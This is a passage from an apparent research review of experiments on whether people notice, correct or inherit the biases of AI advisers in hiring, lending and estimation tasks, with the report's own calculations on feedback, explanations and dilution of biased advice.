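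A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates still reduced the preference for white candidates in well-paid jobs by 44.6%, compared with having no AI. People who said the recommendations had not been important to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these people ignored the AI when its bias was familiar, because that bias was more obvious, but did not recognise the unfamiliar kind.

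### Sixteen rounds with an algorithm that undercounts

Neither hiring study gave people many chances to learn, but Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, gave participants sixteen. In December 2021, they paid 1,263 online workers in the United States to estimate how many dots an image contained, with advice from an algorithm. There were between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed.

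The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the count up to the whole image. Its estimates were always too low because it sampled only from the edges, and the dots were denser in the middle. This is a systematic error rather than discrimination against a group of people, so the experiment bears only indirectly on the kind of bias in the loan study. It does test whether a person notices that advice is always wrong in the same direction, which is a more basic question.

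In each round, participants made a guess, saw the algorithm's estimate and then made a second guess. They earned up to 15 cents for each guess, with closer guesses earning more. One group received no other information. The researchers explained the algorithm to a second group, told a third group the right answer after each round, and did both for a fourth.

People without extra information followed the algorithm in all sixteen rounds. In the first round, the average first guess differed from the algorithm's estimate by a factor of about 3.6, and the average second guess by about 1.8. In the last round, the factors were about 2.0 and 1.6. (These factors are converted from the logarithms in the paper.) Second guesses never moved away from the algorithm's estimates over time, which they should have done if people had learned that the estimates were too low. The typical second guess stayed closer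 to the algorithm's estimate than the first guess.

Even participants whose first guesses were higher than the algorithm's estimate but lower than the true number moved towards the algorithm, which made their guesses worse. At the end, some people wrote that the algorithm's numbers seemed too low, but one thought that it overestimated, and another had come to depend on it. Biermann and colleagues compare the advice to what economists call a credence good, something whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair.

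Most people who gave the algorithm some weight were right to do so, because it was more accurate than participants' own guesses in 14 of the sixteen rounds. In the first round, for example, the true number of dots was around 1,640, the algorithm's estimate was around 600 and the average guess was around 400, if we convert the paper's rounded logarithms back into dots. But people failed to notice that the algorithm's estimate was a lower limit, and they failed to guess higher.

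The same researchers later became more cautious about this result. Their revised paper, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), adds a treatment and has 1,565 participants in total. It moves the finding that people do not learn on their own to an appendix, because the researchers think it depends heavily on the task, and puts more emphasis on the comparison between groups. People who saw the right answer after each round relied less on the algorithm and guessed better, and their own guesses beat the algorithm's in 14 of 16 rounds. That result is the basis for a third view, that outcome feedback explains much of the disagreement between experiments.

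### Bias that remains when the advice is gone

All these studies measured what people did while they could see the advice. If a biased AI also changes how people decide later, taking it away would not undo the harm. The dot-counting experiment contains a hint of this. In the second round, participants made their first guesses on a new problem before seeing the new advice, and those guesses clustered around the algorithm's estimate from the round before.

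Vicente and Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). In three experiments, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, with or without help from a biased AI. The AI influenced their answers. When people who had used it later classified images without it, they made the same mistakes the AI had made.

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports experiments with 1,401 people. People's judgements were slightly biased. For example, they tended to see a group of faces as sadder than it was. An AI trained on those judgements exaggerated the bias, and other people who worked with the AI then became more biased themselves. Glickman and Sharot found that people's bias increased more than when they interacted with other people, partly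 because the AI amplified the bias and partly because of how people regarded the AI. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, cites findings on emotional perception and medical diagnosis as evidence that the problem is widespread. The comparison with hiring needs some care, because people have little to go on except the AI when they do an invented diagnosis task or judge how sad a crowd looks. Recruiters, by contrast, already have opinions about candidates and know that racial discrimination is wrong.

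In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) had people bid in a rental housing scenario with the help of an AI. The more racially biased the AI was, the more unequally people's bids treated racial groups. But once people went back to bidding on their own, their bids no longer showed significant unfairness between the groups, regardless of how biased the AI had been.

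So advice can distort decisions without teaching people a lasting bias. The evidence that people inherit a predictor's bias comes from unfamiliar judgements with no obvious moral content, while the evidence against it comes from a decision about race. This might explain the different results, but the experiments also differ in many other ways, and none deliberately varied the type of judgement. It is also unclear how long any inherited bias lasts, because the experiments tested for it only later in the same session, not in the weeks or months after, for example, a bank replaces its software.

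### Warnings, explanations and later tests

One response to these findings is to warn people that the AI may be wrong. The European experiment effectively did this in plain language, and the professionals still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. That is discouraging, but the warning was about fairness rather than accuracy. Those who received it learned that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but not that following it would cost them money, and it would not have.

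Explaining how an AI works has also had disappointing results. In the dot experiment, the explanation was a set of squares over the image marking where the algorithm had counted, which was enough to work out that it missed the dense centre. People who saw the squares relied on the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Leaving out several participants' unreasonably low guesses shrinks the negative effect but does not eliminate it. Biermann and colleagues take this as evidence that people could detect a bias without being able to correct it. Someone can know that an estimate is too low and still not know how much to add.

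In the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023), one of the three researchers, also treats recognising poor advice and improving on it as separate skills. He still thinks people can be useful overseers. He cites research from a real workplace in which people overruled many of an algorithm's mistaken recommendations, and argues that whether oversight works has to be tested case by case.

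Explanations had an even worse effect in the rental study, where people who saw them made less fair bids. An explanation can make a recommendation seem better justified without making it more correct.

The résumé experiment tested another kind of preparation, an implicit association test that half the participants took before choosing candidates. This sorting task measures how quickly someone links a racial group with high or low status, and employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the order of the tasks changed the effect of job status overall (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's test scores did not predict their choices either, so if the test helped, it probably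 did so by reminding them about stereotypes.

Noticing the bias may matter more. According to Wilson and colleagues, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people judge 520 scenarios with an AI that favoured German or Turkish candidates, and found that people relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. But people who were already sceptical of the AI may have been more likely to notice its bias, so we cannot tell from this result whether noticing it made people rely on the AI less.

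Later evidence is also more encouraging about people's ability to tell good advice from bad. In the treatment that Biermann and colleagues added in 2025, 302 participants saw images with dense centres alternating with images whose dots were spread evenly. The algorithm was accurate for the evenly spread images. Participants followed it more closely on those, and its good performance there did not make them trust it more on the images for which it was unsuitable. They had both an explanation and the right answers, so the result does not show that people can do this unaided.

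The influence of biased advice can also fade over repeated rounds. *Strategic Algorithmic Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which 107 people competed as sellers in a Bertrand game, where the seller with the lower price gets the customers, so competition pushes prices down to a known equilibrium. The algorithm recommended prices above that equilibrium, as if the sellers had agreed to keep prices high. Prices rose at first, especially when the algorithm advised each seller individually, but then moved gradually towards the equilibrium. The algorithm kept some influence, since participants avoided pricing above its recommendation.

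In such a market, a seller who follows advice to charge too much loses customers to rivals who ignore it, whereas a recruiter who follows advice to reject good applicants sees no comparable loss. The study is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people never escape biased advice, but it is only weak evidence about what happens in hiring or lending.

### Why people would take on the bias

Anchoring has the most direct support as an explanation. In the dot experiment, people started from the algorithm's estimate and adjusted it too little, even though they had been asked for their own guess first. The loan experiment also asked for a guess first. Doing so can prevent the advice on the current case from influencing a person's first judgement, but it cannot prevent the influence of what she remembers from the previous case.

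The right answer from the previous round also worked as an anchor. Biermann and colleagues suggest that people who received it were good at judging whether an image had, say, twice as many dots as the last one, and could scale up from a correct count instead of an incorrect one. If so, they improved without necessarily understanding the algorithm any better.

Another possibility is that people accept only advice that matches their own prejudices. This would be worse than simple anchoring, because prejudiced people could use a biased AI as an excuse and ignore a fair one. In the European study, professionals reported which kinds of applicant they preferred before they made any choices. According to the study's conclusion, they followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched theirs and overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they liked.

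The detailed results give less support to this idea. People who said they preferred one kind of applicant tended to choose that kind, but the link was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Prejudice and advice both influenced decisions, apparently without strengthening each other. The researchers had also worried that prejudiced people could discriminate more precisely by using an unbiased AI as an accurate baseline and adjusting it to suit themselves, but they found no sign of this.

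The résumé study does not fit the prejudice explanation well. Participants followed the AI both when it favoured white candidates and when it favoured others. Neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and competence predicted their choices, nor did their hiring experience. Wang and colleagues offer some support for the prejudice explanation, since they found that part of the AI's effect came from people responding differently to its advice for different racial groups. Overall, though, these experiments suggest that people with no particular prejudice can also make biased decisions.

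People may also learn from an AI as they would from a teacher. Someone who has never diagnosed a disease has no standard of her own, so she may treat the AI's answers as correct examples and infer a rule from them. If the AI is consistently wrong about one kind of case, she learns the wrong rule. Unlike an anchor, which should lose its effect soon after it disappears, a learned rule should continue to guide her decisions after the AI is gone. The persistence that Vicente and Matute found fits this explanation, but the return to fair bidding that Wang and colleagues found does not.

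Learning from the AI would also explain why an accurate AI can make people more accurate and a biased one can make them more biased. It is reasonable to learn from an adviser who knows more than you do. People who guessed 400 dots when there were 1,640 had good reason to listen to an adviser who said 600, which was closer. But people who see only the adviser's answers can't find out where the adviser is wrong.

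The table below compares the three experiments most relevant to the question and splits the dot experiment by whether people learned the right answers.

| Study | Participants | Rounds | Outcome feedback | Pay for accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues (run in 2023) | 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | 12 choices between two applicants | No | Yes, based on one chosen applicant's performance | People followed the fair and discriminatory AIs equally, and not very often; the discriminatory AI still turned choices against women |
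| Wilson and colleagues (published 2025) | 528 people in the US, recruited online | 4, of which 3 with AI | No | No, flat $8.65 | Choices matched moderately biased advice and favoured the AI's group 85% to 91% of the time under severe bias |
| Biermann and colleagues, no feedback or explanation (run in 2021) | Online workers in the US, one of four groups totalling 1,263 | 16 | No | Yes, for each guess | People moved towards the algorithm's low estimates in every round |
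| Biermann and colleagues, feedback only (run in 2021) | Online workers in the US, another of the four groups | 16 | Yes, the right answer after each round | Yes, for each guess | People relied less on the algorithm and guessed more accurately |

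## The view that it depends on whether people can learn from the task

In the loan experiment, teams came to outperform a biased predictor, and participants saw how every loan had turned out. In the two hiring experiments, biased advice shifted people's choices, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well. A third view, based on this difference in feedback, holds that whether people correct a biased predictor or follow it depends on the task. They correct it when the task lets them find out where it goes wrong, and otherwise they have little to go on except the advice.

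Two or three experiments cannot settle this, because they also differ in pay, participants and whether the bias made the advice worse. Reviews of many experiments allow a better comparison.

### What the average experiment finds

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review covers 370 effect sizes from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The teams' average shortfall was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so it is small but probably real.

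The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. When the person was better, the team beat both by 0.46. Teams also did worse than the better of the two, by 0.27, on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, which is how most people use a predictor. They did better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, but this figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true value could be zero. Whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

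These results suggest another reading of the loan experiment. Luong and colleagues gave the same feedback to teams with the biased predictor and teams with the unbiased one, but only the teams with the biased predictor ended up outperforming their AI. Feedback cannot explain that difference, but the relative skill of the person and the AI might, since a business student could more plausibly beat the weaker, biased predictor.

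Relative strength does not explain all of the variation between effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and much of it remains unexplained.

### Experiments that told people the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think learning explains part of the rest. They recorded how much opportunity each experiment in the same 74 papers gave people to learn. The typical experiment gave them very little, with one session of about 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback.

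Only ten of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Three of the ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The others reported only a session average, which would hide any learning. None of the 74 compared people with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, only six of which provided outcome feedback.

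They then compared synergy in the experiments with and without feedback. The numbers of effect sizes in the last two rows are not in the paper and were calculated by subtraction.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
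| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| No explanations, with feedback | 74 | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 |
| No explanations, without feedback | 124 | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, teams with feedback would score about 1 point above the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and teams without feedback would score nearly 2 points below. If the teams also got explanations, those with feedback would score 3 points above and those without it 3 points below. Differences of this size could matter to a bank that makes thousands of decisions, but a single loan officer would hardly notice them.

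The intervals are wide. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Both intervals for feedback in the first four rows include zero, so the re-analysis does not establish that teams with feedback achieve synergy. It better supports the weaker claim that they do less badly than teams without feedback. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and call this evidence tentative.

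The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its advice, where the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it. Suppose an AI explains that it rejected a loan applicant because of her debts. A loan officer who later sees which indebted applicants repaid can judge whether that was a good reason. Without seeing outcomes, the officer has only the AI's argument for following its advice. This would also explain why explanations made no difference in the original review, which combined experiments where they helped with others where they did harm.

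In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. The case for feedback therefore depends heavily on the 24 effect sizes in the third row, which come from only a few papers. At least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from one paper, whose participants judged beer reviews, Amazon reviews and questions from a law school admission test.

The comparison is also between experiments run by different researchers on different tasks. Researchers who provide feedback because they care about learning may also choose tasks to which people have something to contribute. Berger and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding each of the factors from the original review to their model, one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. This makes it less likely that a recorded factor, such as the relative strength of person and AI, explains the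 effects, but it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. They accept that their results are correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also point out that session averages include the early trials, before anyone has had time to learn, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with a larger gain over a person working alone in newer data on generative AI. They did not separate experiments with feedback from those without, so these data do not settle whether being able to learn from the task matters.

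### Kind and wicked learning environments

People do not always learn the right lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between kind and wicked settings for learning from experience. According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy, feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind setting and absent or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind setting is weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has current data, and can see the next day whether it rained.

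Berger and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, add a second requirement, that people can see features of each case that help predict the outcome. People have trouble learning when feedback is late or noisy, or when the useful features are missing or hard to make out.

The loan experiment was fairly kind by this standard, because participants got prompt, complete feedback on outcomes and the applications contained useful clues. In the résumé experiment, which was wicked, participants got no feedback and no useful clue distinguished the qualified candidates. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that many experiments on AI advice are unfair in this way, since even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer. In the dot-counting experiment, participants who got the explanation but not the right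 answers were in between, because they had a useful feature but no feedback.

A working bank that learns only about the loans it approves is in a wicked setting, however promptly the results come in.

Berger and colleagues also looked at three experiments whose data show each decision in order. Participants learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, provided the task contained informative signals. That supports the general theory, but people working with a biased predictor must also learn to disagree with it, and to do so more often for one group than for another.

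### What happens when researchers vary the feedback

Berger and colleagues found no experiment of the kind they wanted among the 74 papers, but a few exist elsewhere. In one, the dot-counting experiment, participants relied less on the algorithm when they learned the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran a closer test of whether people learn which advisers to trust in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

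Researchers asked psychology students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. The researchers wanted to know whether students would then accept its answer to the fifth question.

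In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. Those whose chatbot had always been right accepted its fifth answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% for those whose chatbot had always been wrong. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Because these experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and assigned feedback at random. This time the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which is closer to a predictor's bare advice.

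| Share who switched to the wrong answer | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to ignore an AI that was usually wrong, but without feedback the AI's record made no significant difference. This is the best evidence for the third view, because the students differed only in what the researchers showed them.

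The results in the first column, however, give reason to doubt that feedback will expose a biased predictor. Students who had learned that the AI was reliable abandoned a correct and confident answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had received no feedback. A loan officer could come to trust a predictor in the same way if it is right about most applicants and wrong about one group. Feedback would teach her that it is usually right, and she would then follow it when it is wrong. Whether this happens probably depends on whether she can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Participants in the 2025 version of the dot experiment could do this, but they had an explanation as well as feedback.

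The students' opinions of the chatbot did not always match their behaviour. In the second experiment, without feedback, they rated the chatbot that was always right as making fewer errors than the one that was always wrong (3 versus 4 on a seven-point scale), but they accepted both chatbots' last answers equally often. This is the reverse of implicit detection, since they showed some awareness in the survey but none in their final decisions. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may instead have inferred the chatbot's quality from how often they had agreed with it.

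Feedback can also raise people's trust in an AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which outcome feedback moved people's final answers closer to the AI's predictions, and did so more reliably than making the AI easier to understand. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised participants on whether something was over or under 21. They got no explicit feedback and, as a group, showed no learning over time.

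### The same hiring task with different models

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found that people who worked under the same conditions responded differently to different predictors. If learning conditions decided the result, their responses should have been much the same.

In August and September 2019, Peng and colleagues showed online workers in the United States short professional biographies, eight at a time, and asked them to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation. The other four belonged to a similar occupation, such as physicians when the task was to find surgeons. Men and women appeared equally often in both groups. Some workers had no help, and others saw the picks of one of three models: a "bag of words", which scores a biography by its individual words; a neural network, whose workings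 are harder to trace; or a model that chose at random. The screen displayed the picks in the same way for all three models. Peng and colleagues don't mention giving workers feedback on the right answers.

Bias here is the share of qualified women whom people picked minus the share of qualified men whom they picked. A positive figure means people favoured women, and † marks a statistically significant gap.

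| | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag of words alone | People with bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 0.09† | 0.11† | 0.03 | 0.23† | 0.15† |
| Teacher | 0.10† | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Physician | −0.02 | 0.09† | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.07† | −0.03 | −0.16† | −0.16† |

People who worked with the neural network had no significant gender gap in any occupation. People who worked with the bag-of-words model took on its full preference for male surgeons and about half of its extra preference for female paralegals. Peng and colleagues describe the neural network as unbiased, but their figures show that it had significant gaps in three occupations. For paralegals, the team's gap was smaller than both the network's and that of people alone, whereas diluting the network's bias with human judgment would have produced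 a gap between the two.

People followed the bag-of-words model's mistakes 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, and the neural network's 50% to 66% of the time. They followed the random model's mistakes about as often as the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the bag-of-words model more because they found it easier to understand. This would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations without feedback do harm. But it is hard to see how people could have understood a model from a list of its picks.

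Perhaps the bag-of-words model's mistakes were more plausible. Peng and colleagues found that people working alone agreed with the two models at similar rates, but they counted all decisions together instead of looking at the models' errors separately.

Some of these differences may be noise. The random picks carried no information, yet people who saw them favoured male surgeons by 0.13, a significant gap and twice that of people working alone. But the contrast between the two trained models is large enough to suggest that the third view is incomplete, and that people's response to biased advice depends on how its errors look to them as well as on whether they later find out about those errors.

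### Learning about accuracy and learning about fairness

Most of the evidence for the third view concerns accuracy, and accuracy feedback could make a team less fair. In the hiring experiment, both trained models were much better than people at picking the right candidates, and people with the bag of words did better than people with the neural network in all six occupations. If Peng and colleagues had shown the workers their results, the workers would have had good reason to follow the models more closely. Workers who followed the bag of words completely would have had its gap of 0.23 for paralegals instead of 0.15. The same holds for the European experiment, in which most professionals would have earned more by following the discriminatory AI.

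When the bias makes the predictor less accurate, as it did in the loan experiment, feedback does point in the right direction, but people can still miss the lesson. Suppose a participant had kept count of how often the advice to reject turned out right. After 100 loans she would have had 20 out of 35 for Purple and 10 out of 15 for Orange. Even a predictor whose rejections were equally reliable for both colours would produce a difference that large half the time or more, purely by chance. If she had instead looked only at the good loans and counted how many the AI had rejected, she would have found 15 out of 25 for Purple and 5 out of 25 for Orange. Chance would produce that difference less than once in a hundred times. (These calculations use the working paper's counts and come from no source.)

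So the outcomes were enough to reveal the bias, but only to someone who sorted the loans by colour and result. Participants saw only about five good loans in each round, and the summary gave just the AI's overall accuracy. They therefore had ample opportunity to learn that the AI was inaccurate, but much less to learn which borrowers it was inaccurate about.

Researchers can also give people feedback about fairness itself, but this worked poorly in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), where the feedback concerned the participants' own bias and not an AI's. Many participants saw no reason to change because they were confident that they were already fair or disagreed with the system's idea of fairness. Only three people who received this feedback noticed a bias in the specific criteria they were using. Guidance that encouraged people to review their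 criteria and adjust them to a fairness measure motivated them more and left them less confident in their decisions.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice accompanied by a visual explanation of the AI's bias. The explanations made their decisions fairer. The researchers had already measured the bias and showed it to participants as they made their decisions, so participants did not have to discover it from how cases turned out.

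## Whether people noticed the bias or only a weak predictor

In the loan experiment, the predictor that discriminated against Purple applicants was also less accurate. It predicted 60% of the loans correctly, compared with 80% for the unbiased predictor. Participants who relied on it less may have sensed the discrimination, or they may only have seen that it made a lot of mistakes. Luong and colleagues think participants sensed the discrimination but couldn't name it. They base this on two results from the questionnaire after the last round.

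### What participants said about the AI

Luong and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the AI had treated all the loan applicants equally. The biased predictor rejected 60% of good Purple applicants and 20% of good Orange ones. Its average rating was 4.8, compared with 5.1 for the unbiased predictor, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.4). Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants mildly agreed, on average, that even the biased predictor had treated everybody equally.

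Three other questions measured trust. The biased predictor scored 11.3 and the unbiased one 13.3, a statistically significant difference of 15% (p < 0.01). Participants trusted the biased AI less but did not rate it as less fair, and Luong and colleagues infer from this that participants had recognised the bias implicitly.

The researchers had instead predicted that people would rate the biased AI as less fair, and they proposed implicit detection to explain why that prediction failed. This explanation may still be right, but they did not design the experiment to test it. Their reasons for the prediction also show how hard it is to interpret a fairness rating. They cite research showing that people judged fairness in ways that suited their own interests, and they expected participants to give lower ratings to an AI that cost them money. By that logic, even a low fairness rating might have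 come from lost earnings and had nothing to do with Purple applicants.

The nine participants who had extra time rated the biased predictor's fairness at 4.1, while participants who used the unbiased predictor with less time rated it 5.1 (p = 0.08). This is consistent with the idea that people can consciously notice a bias if they have time to look. But all nine took part in the same session, and the two groups differed in both predictor and time. To isolate the effect of time, Luong and colleagues would need to compare the nine with the 35 people who used the same biased predictor at normal speed and rated it 4.8. They don't report that test, and nine people are too few for it to show much.

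The difference in trust has a simpler explanation. Participants saw the AI's accuracy score after every round, and it averaged 60% for one set of participants and 80% for the other. Someone who never looked at the colours would still have trusted the biased predictor less. Accuracy information alone can also change what people do. In one of the 2019 experiments on guessing ages and rating beauty that Luong and colleagues review, telling people the AI's error rate reduced their errors.

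### How much dilution can explain

The error rates in the final decisions might still provide evidence that the questionnaire does not. If participants had noticed that the predictor treated Purple and Orange differently, their decisions should be less biased than those of people who simply ignored some of its advice. The calculations that follow are this report's own approximate arithmetic, based on the averages in the working paper.

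Suppose each participant took the AI's answer on a fixed share of the loans, w, regardless of the colour or the advice, and used her own judgement on the rest. Then, for accuracy and for every error rate:

team rate = w × AI's rate + (1 − w) × her own rate

Half of the loans were good, so a team's accuracy is 1 minus the average of its false positive and false negative rates. That gives about 69.5% for teams with the biased predictor and 74.5% for teams with the unbiased one. The predictors' accuracies (60% and 80%) differ by 20 points and the teams' by 5, so w is 5/20, or 0.25. Participants' own accuracy must then be about 73%, since 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 73 is 69.8 and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 73 is 74.8.

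Two unknowns can nearly always be chosen to fit two averages, so this match proves nothing. The gaps between the colours are a better test because they weren't used to choose those values. The table assumes that a participant working alone would get 27% of every kind of loan wrong.

| | Biased AI, calculated | Biased AI, observed | Unbiased AI, calculated | Unbiased AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
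| Accuracy | 69.8% | 69.5% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| False positive gap | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| False negative gap | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| False positive rate, Purple | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| False negative rate, Orange | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The calculated gaps are about 5 points too small for both the biased and the unbiased predictor. Teams evidently had a small gap against Purple even when the AI had none. If participants' own decisions had a gap of about 7 points, the calculation would give a gap of about 5 points with the unbiased predictor and 15 points with the biased one, close to the observed gaps.

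Those 7 points could arise without any prejudice about colours. According to Luong and colleagues' regression, teams with the unbiased predictor had a false positive gap of about 0.65 against Purple in round ten, but slightly favoured Purple in five of the other seven rounds in the analysis. One or two good Purple loans that looked bad on paper in round ten could produce that pattern.

A participant who followed the AI's advice on one loan in four and noticed nothing would therefore have produced roughly the observed results. One who had detected the bias should have discounted the advice most where it was skewed, so less of the AI's skew than of its general inaccuracy would have reached her decisions. But about 0.20 of the extra false positive gap and 0.26 of the extra false negative gap carried over, compared with 0.25 of the difference in accuracy. These figures give no sign that participants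 treated advice about the two colours differently. However, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) are about 0.1 for the false positive figure and 0.08 for the false negative one, so the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some detection.

The weight may also have differed among participants. If their own accuracy was 72%, the averages fit people who deferred to the AI on 21% of loans when it was biased and 31% when it was not. Trust scores differed in the same direction, and this explanation fits the gaps about as well. If it is right, people responded only to how often the biased predictor was wrong.

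Luong and colleagues could check part of this, because every participant decided on each loan before seeing the advice. The accuracy of those initial decisions would show whether 73% is roughly correct.

A constant weight on the AI's predictions cannot explain why teams gained on the AI over the rounds, but a weight that fell as the poor accuracy scores came in might. In that case, teams would have learned that the AI was weak, but not necessarily that it was biased.

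### What ten rounds of results could reveal

A participant who counted how many good loans of each colour the AI had rejected would have seen a clear difference by the last round. How soon the difference would have stood out from chance depends on its standard error. With n good loans of each colour, that is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n) = √(0.4 / n)

A round had about 2.5 good loans of each colour on average, so after one round the standard error is 0.4, which is as large as the gap itself. The table gives the gap as a multiple of its standard error. Researchers usually want a multiple of about two before they take a difference seriously. The last column does the same for the gap in approval rates, where the AI approved 30% of Purple and 70% of Orange applications. (These figures come from no source and assume that each colour's loans were spread evenly over the rounds.)

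| After | Good loans of each colour | Gap in false positive rates | All loans of each colour | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 5 rounds | 12.5 | 2.2 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 10 rounds | 25 | 3.2 | 50 | 4.4 |

A participant who kept a perfect tally would have had fairly clear evidence of discrimination by the halfway point and strong evidence by the end. One relying on memory, with a minute to look at each round's results, would have needed more rounds.

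The difference in approval rates was easier to see, because the advice alone revealed it and the screen highlighted each applicant's colour. Participants still rated the AI as nearly even-handed. They may not have been watching the colours, or they may have assumed that Purple applicants were more likely to default, a sensible guess until enough results had come in to show that both groups defaulted equally often.

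A bias this large is unusually easy to detect. If a predictor instead rejected 30% of good applicants in one group and 20% in another, good applicants in the first group would be wrongly rejected 50% more often, but the gap would reach 3.2 standard errors only after about 380 good applicants from each group. At the pace of the loan experiment, that would take about 150 rounds, or 1,500 loans, with participants seeing the outcome of every loan. Nobody could reliably learn of this bias from experience in an hour-long session.

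### Acting on a bias without reporting it

In the loan experiment, Luong and colleagues used people's trust to infer whether they had detected the bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), the study of German and Turkish candidates that Wilson and colleagues cited, asked people directly whether they had noticed a bias and also measured how they responded to it.

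The 260 participants, nearly all of whom lived in Germany or Austria, screened applicants for two jobs, a manager in AI and a software developer. For each job they saw eight applicants, each with a photo, name, age, degrees and previous positions. Each applicant also had a score out of 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm, and participants could change any score with a slider. In the biased version, Turkish applicants scored ten points lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection of two. In the unbiased version, equally qualified applicants scored within two points of each other.

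About 60% of the people who had the biased version did not report its bias when asked. But people with the biased version changed the scores more than people with the unbiased version did (11.8 compared with 9.5 on the researchers' measure, p = 0.005). Some people therefore seem to have detected the bias implicitly, correcting for it without being aware of it.

The correction could also have come from the minority who noticed the bias. The study includes two pairs per job in which a German and a Turkish applicant were equally qualified. Based on the average edits to these pairs in the two versions, participants closed about four points of the ten-point penalty. The average would be the same if the 40% who noticed had removed the whole penalty and everyone else had left it alone. (This calculation is the report's own, and individual edits varied widely.) Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also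 found that people who relied on the algorithm less were more likely to notice the bias.

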